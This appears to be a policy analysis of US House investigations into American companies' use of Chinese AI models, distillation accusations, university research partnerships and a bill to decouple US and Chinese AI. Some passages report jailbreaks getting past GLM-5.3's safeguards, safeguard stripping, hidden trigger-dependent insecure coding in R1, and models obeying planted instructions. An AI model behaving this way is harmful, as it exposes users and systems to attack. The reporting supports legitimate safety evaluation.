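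Anysphere's Composer 2 is the best evidence that the use of Chinese models is hard to track. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model, and programmers who paid for Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, had no obvious way to know.

The committees' broader figure is weaker evidence. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads include models that engineers try and don't keep, and the figure as reported is not limited to American users. The committees call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any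 of the three had broken the law.

The chairmen largely accept the companies' reasoning on price and quality. They write that the United States has no competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. American companies publish open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. But The Jerusalem Post notes that the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese.

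### Distillation and the April report

The committees' third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The House Select Committee on China had already argued this on its own in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which it released on 16 April 2026, 13 days before the letters to Airbnb and Anysphere.

Most of the April report is about hardware, much of which Chinese companies obtain legally. They spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. American export controls also did not stop them from using chips remotely, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The committee also lists smuggling cases. In the largest, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026 with diverting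 $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China.

The House Select Committee on China explains that the word "steal" in the title is meant in a "broader strategic sense", because some of the conduct exploits gaps that existing law "does not always reach cleanly". This explanation is more careful than the committee's 2025 report, which called distillation stealing without saying which law it broke.

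The evidence on distillation had also improved. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" involving more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like a busy customer, so a company would have to detect coordination between accounts. OpenAI reported that most of the adversarial distillation it saw seemed to come from China. Google also saw a sharp rise in attacks on its Gemini models, but did not blame only China.

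The April report also describes a market of Chinese resellers that give customers access to American models despite the developers' restrictions. One of them, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" and counts Alibaba, Tencent, Tsinghua University and Peking University among its customers. Both universities belong to CnAISDA, China's AI safety network. Being customers does not show that they distilled anything, since a Chinese researcher would also need a reseller to have Claude check some code. An American university lawyer who read the passage might still advise against a joint project with them.

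On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the government's own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object that these companies used proxies and shared subscriptions to get around geographic limits and broke the American developers' terms of use.

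The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that K3 displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its release on 16 July 2026.

For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models involved but not the account records outsiders would need to check the claim. The dates given for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but even then "mid-2025" is too early for Sonnet 4.5. The error does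 not refute the general charge, which also rests on the American companies' own disclosures, but it gives outsiders more reason to ask for the underlying records.

The Chinese side of this dispute is sparsely documented. DeepSeek's denial in *Nature* in 2025 concerned R1 and OpenAI's models, so it does not address the later charges about Claude. Neither the April report's account of distillation nor the agencies' passage on Moonshot includes a response from the companies accused.

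Some American expertise reaches Chinese developers through ordinary sales. According to a Forbes story cited in the November report, American data-labelling firms, which prepare training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. The committees do not present the figure as confirmed.

### Huawei, DJI and the cost of leaving

In the foreword, the chairmen write that the United States "has seen this movie before." In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE endangered American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern with drones. Police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted cheap drones from DJI, another Chinese company, before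 the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

This history supports the fourth finding, that Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries depend on them, and that Chinese developers have begun to charge for that dependence. China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy that combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers operate at heavy losses. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

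The comparison with Huawei is right that models are harder to trace than telecom equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and put it in another product. The comparison is less convincing about how hard models are to remove. Carriers had to send workers up towers to remove Huawei equipment, while DoorDash told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

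Beijing also has limited leverage over existing users. IANS points out that a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Xi gave mixed signals at a Shanghai conference in July, urging his audience to encourage open source but also warning about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China. Restricting access would hurt American companies that had come to expect a cheap new model every few months, but it would also push them towards American suppliers, as the chairmen want.

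### Zhipu's model and hidden behaviour

The fifth finding is that Chinese models are becoming more dangerous and that they can behave differently from American ones in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

The main example of danger is GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, at first only for trusted partners, and that it also announced a service that uses the model to scan software for vulnerabilities. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

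In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, from a software flaw to a working attack. They compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders five months earlier because of this ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's assessment and a test by the security firm Irregular are consistent with these findings. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for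 an openly available model.

The committees add that a user could strip out the model's safeguards for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Anthropic's result suggests that many attackers would not need to spend that much.

The chairmen conclude from this evidence that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The research organisation Epoch AI, however, measured almost exactly that gap. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months. The chairmen have a stronger case for disputing the word "safely", because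 a six-month lag gives little protection if the trailing developer then lets anyone download capabilities that the leading developer had considered too dangerous to release.

As an example of hidden behaviour, the committees cite the kind of effect that CrowdStrike found in R1, which wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A standard coding test would probably miss this, because a test prompt asking for a payment form would not normally mention the Uyghurs. A tester has to suspect the trigger before looking for it. This is a good argument for more varied tests of any model whose training a customer cannot inspect, including most American ones.

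### Downloaded weights and hosted services

The risks of using a Chinese model differ a good deal depending on where it runs, but the chairmen treated open-weight models and systems that customers access over the internet as one problem when they opened the inquiry (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

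| Risk | Service hosted in China | Weights on a company's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data reaches the developer | Yes, in normal use | No, unless the company's own system leaks it |
| Chinese authorities can demand that data from the developer | Yes | No, because the developer does not have it |
| The developer changes or filters answers without notice | Yes | No, the copy stays as it was |
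| Training has given the model a political slant | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes insecure code or obeys planted instructions | Possible | Possible |
| The developer withdraws access or raises prices | Yes, at once | Only for later versions |

The committees now acknowledge that a company that runs a Chinese model on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China, IANS reports. The main privacy charge against DeepSeek's app therefore hardly applies to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers.

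The remaining risks come from the model weights. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widely used Chinese systems can carry Party ideology and security flaws abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". How much this matters depends on the task. A political slant would rarely affect a summary of a complaint about a broken shower. Insecure code would matter much more in a coding product such as Cursor, although CrowdStrike tested a DeepSeek model and its result may not hold for the Moonshot model that Anysphere used. An agent that obeys planted instructions could also leak customer data from an American server, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much more likely than American ones to obey such instructions.

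Much of the report's most alarming evidence is unrelated to American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A criminal can download that model regardless of which models Airbnb uses. The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. American companies use some of the same model families, but this does not give the Chinese military access to those companies. A company that runs a model's free weights privately also does not automatically send money or data to the developer, although its use may add to the model's reputation.

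### What the committees recommend

The report's 12 recommendations come in five groups:

- "Build the American Alternative" responds to the shortage of competitive American models. The chairmen want a national open-weight initiative, with access to federal computing for developers and government agencies as customers.
- "Know What Is Running" addresses cases like Composer 2. A provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would let buyers trace where the technology came from.
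- "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" answers the evidence on GLM-5.3 and other cyber threats.
- "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" follows from the distillation charges.
- "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies" reflects the lesson the chairmen draw from Huawei and DJI, that Washington acted too late.

The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They do not appear to seek a general ban on private use. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies welcomed the report and predicted that companies left to themselves would "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. Two days before publication, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering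 a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The committees' clearest finding is how little customers know, so a disclosure rule would fit the evidence on tracing better than a ban would.

The proposal for American open-weight models is in tension with the warning about GLM-5.3, because criminals could also download equally capable American weights and try to strip out the safeguards. American models would reduce dependence on China and worries about Chinese censorship, but they would not by themselves make hacking tools scarcer. Hedlin also wants the United States to lead in open-weight models, but makes safer ones the priority.

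None of the five groups covers research or safety testing with Chinese developers, and press accounts of the recommendations mention no such proposal. The closest is a call to evaluate Chinese models systematically. American testers can do this without the developer's help once the weights are public, as CAISI and its British counterpart did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But by then it is too late to fix the released copies, because a developer loses control of a model's weights when it publishes them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). During Zhipu's weeks of limited release in August, outside specialists had a chance to press for stronger safeguards. The recommendations do not address whether Americans should use such a chance.

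The April report could make it harder to discuss safety with Chinese developers. The Select Committee wanted Congress to direct the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which already included Zhipu. It also asked Congress to treat adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, under a definition that a breach of a developer's terms of use could satisfy on its own. Each proposal would give a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against conversations about safety, though neither forbids them. The letters to Airbnb and Anysphere might have the same effect, because a request for a company's communications with Chinese model providers could cover an engineer's email telling Alibaba about a security flaw in Qwen.

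## The investigations of university partnerships

The Select Committee relied partly on private documents and classified briefings to investigate companies, but it has relied more on public research papers and web pages to investigate universities. Between September 2024 and December 2025, it published reports in which it argued that American money and expertise had strengthened China's armed forces through coauthored papers and joint institutes. It produced two of the reports with the House Education and Workforce Committee.

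### Counting joint papers

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *CCP on the Quad* (2024) followed an investigation of about a year and a half. Republican staff looked for papers that acknowledged money from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies and had at least one author at a Chinese institution. They found 8,829 Pentagon-funded papers from 2014 to 2024, and another 185 with intelligence funding. In wider searches, they found more than 30,000 papers with National Science Foundation funding and more than 70,000 with funding from any part of the federal government.

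The endnotes link to some of these searches in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers. The searches find papers with an author in China, a funder from a list of American agencies and a publication date in the chosen years. Anyone can repeat them, so these counts are easier to check than much of the evidence against DeepSeek. But the results don't show which author the American grant supported or what each author contributed.

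Staff then sorted the Pentagon-funded papers by subject. They concluded that the "vast majority" were advanced research in "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, or in critical and emerging ones. The 16 subject headings are very broad, ranging from hypersonics, with 17 papers, to biology and biotechnology, with 1,759. Together they include all 8,829 papers, so staff counted every paper as strategic technology. Because the classification excluded no papers, it cannot show that Chinese scientists sought out sensitive subjects.

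The better evidence comes from papers that staff read individually. These covered high-performance explosives, tracking underwater targets, radar detection and networks for coordinating drones. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes them as part of a "small sample" but does not give its size or explain how staff chose it, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many of the 8,829 papers have obvious military uses. The yearly number of joint papers had been falling since 2018, although the committee expected more than 500 in 2024.

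### How a university counts as military-linked

The committee judged whether Chinese partners were military-linked mainly by their institution. It divided universities into four categories, drawing on work by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that keeps a public database of Chinese universities' defence ties.

| Category | Universities | Link to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
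| 1 | Military universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology | The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, controls them directly |
| 2 | The "Seven Sons of National Defense", such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology | They spend about half their research budgets on projects with clear military uses |
| 3 | About 60 top national universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, and some provincial ones | A state agency for the defence industry, SASTIND, helps supervise them |
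| 4 | Civilian universities with defence laboratories, defence research areas or security credentials | Varies; more than 150 universities hold credentials for classified work |

A category 1 university trains officers and develops weapons for the armed forces, whereas a category 3 university may have a defence laboratory on the same campus as a law school and a hospital. The committee acknowledges that military involvement "varies significantly", but its definition of China's "defense research and industrial base" includes every university that SASTIND helps supervise. A paper written with a Tsinghua economist would therefore count as a defence-linked collaboration, as would a paper written with a missile designer.

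Americans have reason to be wary of category 3 universities. Tianjin University, which is in that category, houses major defence laboratories and can do classified research. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 after it was involved in a scheme to steal American technology. Tsinghua planned a laboratory specifically for military AI, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. An American who works with a civilian department at such a university cannot be certain that the work will stay in that department.

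### What joint authorship shows

Since 1985, American policy has generally not restricted "fundamental research", meaning unclassified work intended for publication. If everyone can read the results, there seems little point in stopping a Chinese scientist from helping to produce them. The House Select Committee on the CCP accepts this for most subjects, but argues that in sensitive technologies, scientists who work together also pass on practical know-how that never appears in the published paper.

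The committee's graphene case supports this argument. A Georgia Tech physicist, "Researcher 5" in the report, had received more than $5 million in federal funding. In 2015 he began setting up a research centre at Tianjin University with a former postdoctoral colleague. In 2024 the team announced a working semiconductor made of graphene, an ultra-thin form of carbon, and wrote that it had done most of the work at the Tianjin centre. The centre had a joint laboratory with a state-owned company that supplies China's aerospace and defence industries.

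Besides co-authorship, the evidence in that case includes years of work in China, a laboratory there and a partnership with a military supplier. By comparison, an engineer in Texas with a Navy grant might write a paper with a former student who teaches in Beijing. The student may have done all his work in Texas. He may have supplied data that the engineer could not get elsewhere, or taught the engineer a new method. A search of funding acknowledgements would count this paper the same way as the graphene paper.

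The House Select Committee on the CCP published its best evidence that China's military gained from a partnership in a later report, *Fox in the Henhouse*. Its investigators obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". Chinese institutions have reasons to exaggerate their usefulness to the state, but the document is still more direct evidence than a list of co-authors.

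Other claims have weaker support. In the 2024 report, the committee links a scientist's work on metallic nitrogen to "fourth-generation" nuclear weapons, citing popular Chinese military websites. The scientist's American university told the committee that he had since ended his work with Chinese institutions.

The House Select Committee on the CCP also complains that scientific exchange is one-sided. China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, for instance, while its own scholars use American libraries and the open internet. The complaint is fair, but it is not necessarily a reason to end joint work. If Americans can read less of what Chinese laboratories publish, working with their scientists becomes one of the few ways left to learn what those laboratories are doing.

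### Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Pittsburgh

*CCP on the Quad* also examined three joint institutes. Chinese law requires the Chinese side to hold a majority on the board of such an institute, and each institute must have a Communist Party cell. At the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, founded in 2015, the Chinese side held seven board seats and Berkeley held four. The Shenzhen government's funding commitment had grown to at least $220 million by 2018.

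Staff found 317 papers that the institute's researchers had written with colleagues at the Seven Sons. The institute had also worked with Huawei and had contracts or agreements with companies that supply the Chinese military. Fourteen Berkeley academics worked on federal grants worth more than $18.5 million while teaching at the institute. The table of papers does not separate Berkeley staff from Tsinghua staff and students, so it does not show how often American researchers were involved. It also does not give the institute's total output.

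Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. Berkeley received nearly $22 million from an American foundation belonging to Tsinghua and did not report it on time. It told the committees that it had not recognised the foundation as a foreign source because the foundation was an American entity. Berkeley also argued that money given to the Shenzhen institute fell outside the rules because the institute was legally separate. Shortly before the report appeared, Berkeley told investigators that it had begun giving up its ownership of the institute.

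In 2016, Georgia Tech signed a 20-year agreement with Tianjin University and the Shenzhen government. The Chinese side held five of the eight seats on the management committee of the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that nine prominent Georgia Tech academics who taught at the institute had managed more than 140 federal grants over their careers, at least 65 of them while teaching there. The House committee argued that these academics were training students at a blacklisted university in the same subjects that American agencies had paid the academics to study. Georgia Tech also reported a $17 million contract in January 2024, about eight years late, and said the omission was unintentional.

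On 10 September 2024, Moolenaar praised Georgia Tech for closing its institute (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar on Georgia Tech's Decision to Cut Ties with Tianjin University*). The Select Committee had opened its inquiry into the partnership only that summer, although Tianjin University had been on the Entity List for nearly four years. The partnership had remained lawful because the listing does not forbid fundamental research.

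Although they left their partnerships, both universities disputed many of the report's findings, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Georgia Tech also rejected the committee's claims in a statement, according to NTD's *China Exploits US-Funded Research to Boost Military, Report Says*. A university that believes a partnership is harmless may still end it to avoid a dispute with Congress, especially if the university depends on federal research money.

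The University of Pittsburgh complained that the committees had not consulted it about its institute with Sichuan University, which is also on the Entity List. The report's account of its methods supports the complaint, since it describes staff obtaining documents and information from Berkeley and Georgia Tech but mentions no such request to Pittsburgh. The section on Pittsburgh's institute is only about three pages long and relies mostly on papers, websites and Chinese press releases.

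The most serious item in that section is that the institute's dean, who also held a leadership position at Pittsburgh's engineering school, had worked with a Chinese aircraft design institute on converting heat into power for hypersonic vehicles. Other evidence is much weaker. The committee objects to the students' military training and national security lessons, but concedes that these are normal at Chinese universities.

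### Pentagon-funded papers from 2023 to 2025

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, released on 5 September 2025, the Select Committee focused on the Defense Department. It identified about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. More than 300 Pentagon grants supported the papers. Over 700 of the papers, just over half, involved collaboration with China's defence research and industrial base.

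Staff used a commercial database, Dimensions, with help from two outside research-security specialists. They then looked up co-authors and laboratories, mostly in Chinese-language sources, and sometimes found ties that English-language pages omit. For example, several laboratories have "national defence" in their Chinese names but not their English ones. This is one of the report's most useful findings for universities, because an American scientist who cannot read Chinese could easily miss such ties.

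The headline numbers grew when the committee publicised the report. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) says that "approximately 800" papers involved "Chinese defense entities". A week later, the committee's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025) called these entities "Chinese military entities". Many of the institutions the report itself counts are civilian universities in category 3.

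The press releases also put the funding at more than $2.5 billion. If the papers drew on a little over 300 grants, that would be about $8 million per grant, or $1.8 million per paper. The total probably covers the full value of the grants, including years of work in which no Chinese partner took part. In 2024 the committee had cited "hundreds of millions" of dollars over a decade for a much larger set of papers. The two sums therefore cannot measure the same thing, and neither is an estimate of money that reached China.

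The count of about 700 papers a year is also hard to compare with the roughly 500 that the committee had earlier projected for 2024, because the two reports used different databases and criteria. The release blamed the "Biden-era Defense Department", although the period studied includes the first months of Trump's second term and the earlier report had put the peak in 2018, during his first term.

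Some of the report's case studies would worry most readers, because the Chinese partners were military even by a narrow definition. In one, the U.S. Air Force and Navy both supported a paper on two-dimensional materials that had authors from the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the Chinese military. In another, American researchers worked with a computing centre that belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex.

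Beijing has previously said that scientific cooperation benefits both countries and helps them cope with global challenges, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment on the report. In response to the charge that scrutiny discriminates against scientists of Chinese descent, the House Select Committee on the CCP blames Beijing for singling them out, citing Chinese government plans that encourage Chinese scholars overseas to bring technology home. These plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but they do not show that any particular scientist has complied.

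The House Select Committee on the CCP examined the admission of Chinese students to American universities in another report that September, *From Ph.D. to PLA*. The committee argued that calling research "fundamental" makes it "more easily exploitable", because China uses open science to improve weapons. This claim goes further than the argument about know-how. If published results are the danger, ending joint papers will not remove it, because Chinese engineers can still read what Americans publish on their own.

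The Pentagon adopted several proposals from the House Select Committee on the CCP in a memo of 9 December 2025. According to the committee, these include a shared store of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated vetting. In *Containment Breach*, a report released that month, the committee accused the Energy Department of collaborating with China's military on research, including with organisations already under American restrictions. This time the committee published its data on papers and awards alongside the report, so critics can check which papers it counted and why.

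### Which joint institutes closed

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025) followed up on the joint institutes. It lists eight American universities that had closed one:

- The University of California, Berkeley
- Georgia Tech
- The University of Pittsburgh
- The University of Michigan
- Oakland University
- The University of Detroit Mercy
- Eastern Michigan University
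- The University of Illinois

The report gives no closing dates. Georgia Tech had announced its decision by 10 September 2024, and Berkeley had started to withdraw by the time *CCP on the Quad* appeared that month. The other six had closed or announced their exit by September 2025.

The committees identified 21 high-risk institutes and opened direct inquiries into nine. Eight of the nine closed, and the ninth, Duke University's institute in Kunshan, remained open and under investigation. The 12 institutes that the committees named but did not directly investigate all appeared to be still operating a year later. The direct inquiries therefore seem to have mattered more than the 2024 report, to which Washington Square News (2025), New York University's student newspaper, attributed all eight closures.

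The committees chose where to send their letters, so this was not a controlled experiment, and they may have chosen the institutes with the most serious problems. Four of the eight universities that closed one are in Michigan, Moolenaar's home state, where a letter from him may have more influence. Still, a gap of eight out of nine against none out of 12 is hard to explain without the letters. It suggests that universities can tolerate unfavourable publicity but find a direct inquiry much harder to ignore.

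The committees also wanted many partnerships beyond these 21 to end. They found nearly 150 with Chinese institutions linked to the defence sector and described more than 50 of them in a table. Staff applied six tests to the Chinese partners in the table. They checked whether each partner was a defence university, whether a defence agency supervised it, and whether it hosted defence laboratories or courses. They also checked for permission or facilities to do classified research, and for links to military users or espionage.

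All six tests concern the Chinese university as a whole, so the table includes programmes that are unlikely to pose a threat. These include master's degrees in nursing, a programme in English, a master's in law that Temple University runs with Tsinghua and a doctorate in public health that Johns Hopkins runs with Tsinghua. The committee's press release puts three joint degrees with the Seven Sons at the top of its "most alarming" partnerships. These degrees are in management information systems, accounting and international economics.

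The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that teaching programmes give Chinese institutions lasting access to American universities with valuable expertise in fields beyond those being taught. That could happen if a programme brought students to an American campus or introduced engineers to one another. An accounting course taught in Beijing would provide much less access. The committee's case is stronger for its other examples, such as the University of Houston's engineering institute with Dalian Maritime University, which has done research paid for by China's Ministry of State Security.

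NYU Shanghai was among the institutes still open. The committee criticised its links with East China Normal University, which hosts a physics laboratory that works with a defence laboratory and a blacklisted aerospace company. One NYU professor at the two universities' joint physics institute had received more than a million yuan from a Chinese talent programme for work on quantum computing.

The remaining institutes' host universities had reported about $680 million in Chinese gifts and contracts, though the committee admits that some of this money may be unrelated to the institutes. The Education Department has resumed enforcing the reporting rules, and by September 2025 it had opened reviews of Harvard, Berkeley, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Berkeley and Michigan faced these reviews even though each had closed an institute.

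### The AI cases

AI is a fairly small part of the committee's evidence. In the 2024 count, "AI and autonomy" accounted for 695 of the 8,829 Pentagon-funded papers, or about 8%. The most detailed AI case is about a person who moved to China.

The House Select Committee on the CCP calls Zhu Songchun "Researcher 2", but its endnotes cite Chinese articles that name him. Zhu was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 2002 to 2020 and received at least $30 million in federal grants over three decades. Some of his Pentagon-funded work dealt with robots for intelligence and surveillance. The committee says he also joined several Chinese talent programmes and took a role at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.

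In 2017 Zhu founded an AI company in Los Angeles that soon moved to China, where state-owned companies invested more than $60 million in it. By autumn 2020 he had returned to China full-time. He became a chair professor at Tsinghua and Peking universities and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which aims to build AI with broad, human-like abilities. He has compared its importance to that of China's early nuclear and satellite programmes. UCLA told the committee that he had received no outside research funding through the university since November 2020 and had retired in 2022.

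Zhu's career shows that expertise developed with American grants can end up in a Chinese national project. It is less clear what rule would have prevented this, since scientists who emigrate take their knowledge with them. The committee's evidence of continuing ties is more relevant to policy. BIGAI researchers had co-written at least seven recent papers with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or the Office of Naval Research, and Zhu's former colleagues at UCLA were still publishing with BIGAI staff.

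The joint institutes also had AI links. A Berkeley AI specialist with Pentagon funding taught at the Shenzhen institute while doing research with the Chinese technology company Tencent and with CloudMinds, which the US government blacklisted in 2020. The institute's building also housed "Supermind", a platform that uses AI to track scientists around the world and identify people China might recruit. Students at Georgia Tech's institute interned at Chinese companies, including Intellifusion, which sells AI tools to Chinese police and is on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang.

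*Fox in the Henhouse* also cites a 2025 paper by researchers from two American universities, Arizona State and Texas at Austin, and two Chinese ones, Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The paper concerns Markov decision processes, a mathematical way to describe an agent that repeatedly chooses an action without being sure of the result. The House Select Committee on the CCP emphasises their use in autonomous weapons and cyber defence, but they have been a standard tool since the 1950s, and programmers use them for many purposes, including robotics and stock control.

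The committee's two better arguments about this paper concern its funding. The Navy had awarded the grant for planning missions for "swarms of autonomous systems", which is plainly a military purpose. NASA had also contributed money, and American law forbids NASA to fund direct cooperation with Chinese institutions without special approval. The committee is inconsistent about how likely a breach is, writing in one place that the collaboration "may" violate this law and in another that it is a "likely direct violation".

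### AI safety and the universities in category 3

None of these AI cases is about AI safety, and none of the joint institutes the committee investigated was set up to study it. The nearest example is work that researchers from a Chinese military university presented at a robotics conference, which Georgia Tech hosted through its Shenzhen institute in 2019. They presented ways to protect AI systems from adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make a system fail. For example, a sticker on a road sign might make a self-driving car misread the sign.

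Safety researchers study such attacks because an AI system that is easy to fool is dangerous in ordinary use, and armies study them because they want drones that an enemy cannot fool. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists the presentation next to research on hypersonic weapons, which is reasonable given who presented it. But the same knowledge would count as safety research if it came from a civilian laboratory. The committee's chart of papers with intelligence funding uses the heading "Trusted AI and Autonomy", which could easily include work on making AI systems more reliable.

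The committee's classification also covers the universities where an American would look for Chinese colleagues in this field. Tsinghua and Peking are in category 3 and belong to CnAISDA, China's AI safety network. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of the network's leaders, are professors at Tsinghua. Zhejiang University, which worked with Huawei on a safer version of DeepSeek's R1, is also in category 3. Another CnAISDA member, the Institute of Automation, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the committee describes as "purposefully and directly tied" to military research.

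In 2024 the committee recommended that Congress bar federally funded researchers from working on critical or emerging technologies with universities that SASTIND helps supervise. Moolenaar later took up the idea in his SAFE Research Act. The committee counts AI as one of these technologies, and its recommendation makes no exception for safety. If an American with a Pentagon grant and a colleague at Tsinghua published a test that detects when an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability, the committee's method would count their paper as strategic technology shared with China's defence base, even if anyone could download the test for free.

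## Bills to ban Chinese AI and joint AI research

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint AI research and some investment. Research for a safety paper by an American and a Tsinghua colleague would be a federal offence, whoever funded it, whereas the Select Committee's method would add the paper to a count of suspect collaborations. Ben Brooks, an AI research fellow at Harvard, called the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI" to date, according to TechInformed (2025).

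### What Hawley would ban

The bill's reach depends on how Hawley defines artificial intelligence and "entity of concern". He extends an existing legal definition of AI to cover, among other things, any "software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, aid decisions or collect data, which would include a payroll spreadsheet. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, conclude that the definition inadvertently covers all software.

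Hawley's bill defines an entity of concern as any university or research institution organised under Chinese law, any company with its legal home, headquarters, main business or main stock listing in China, or any part of the Chinese government, Communist Party or armed forces. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. Unlike the Select Committee, which sorted Chinese universities by their defence ties, the bill treats a provincial teacher-training college the same way as the National University of Defense Technology.

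| Conduct | When the ban starts | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or exporting any to China (section 3) | 180 days after enactment | If wilful, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine; otherwise civil penalties |
| Doing AI research in China or with an entity of concern, or passing research information to or from one (section 4) | No delay specified | Fines of $1 million for a person and $100 million for an organisation; loss of federal grants, contracts and licences; no prison |
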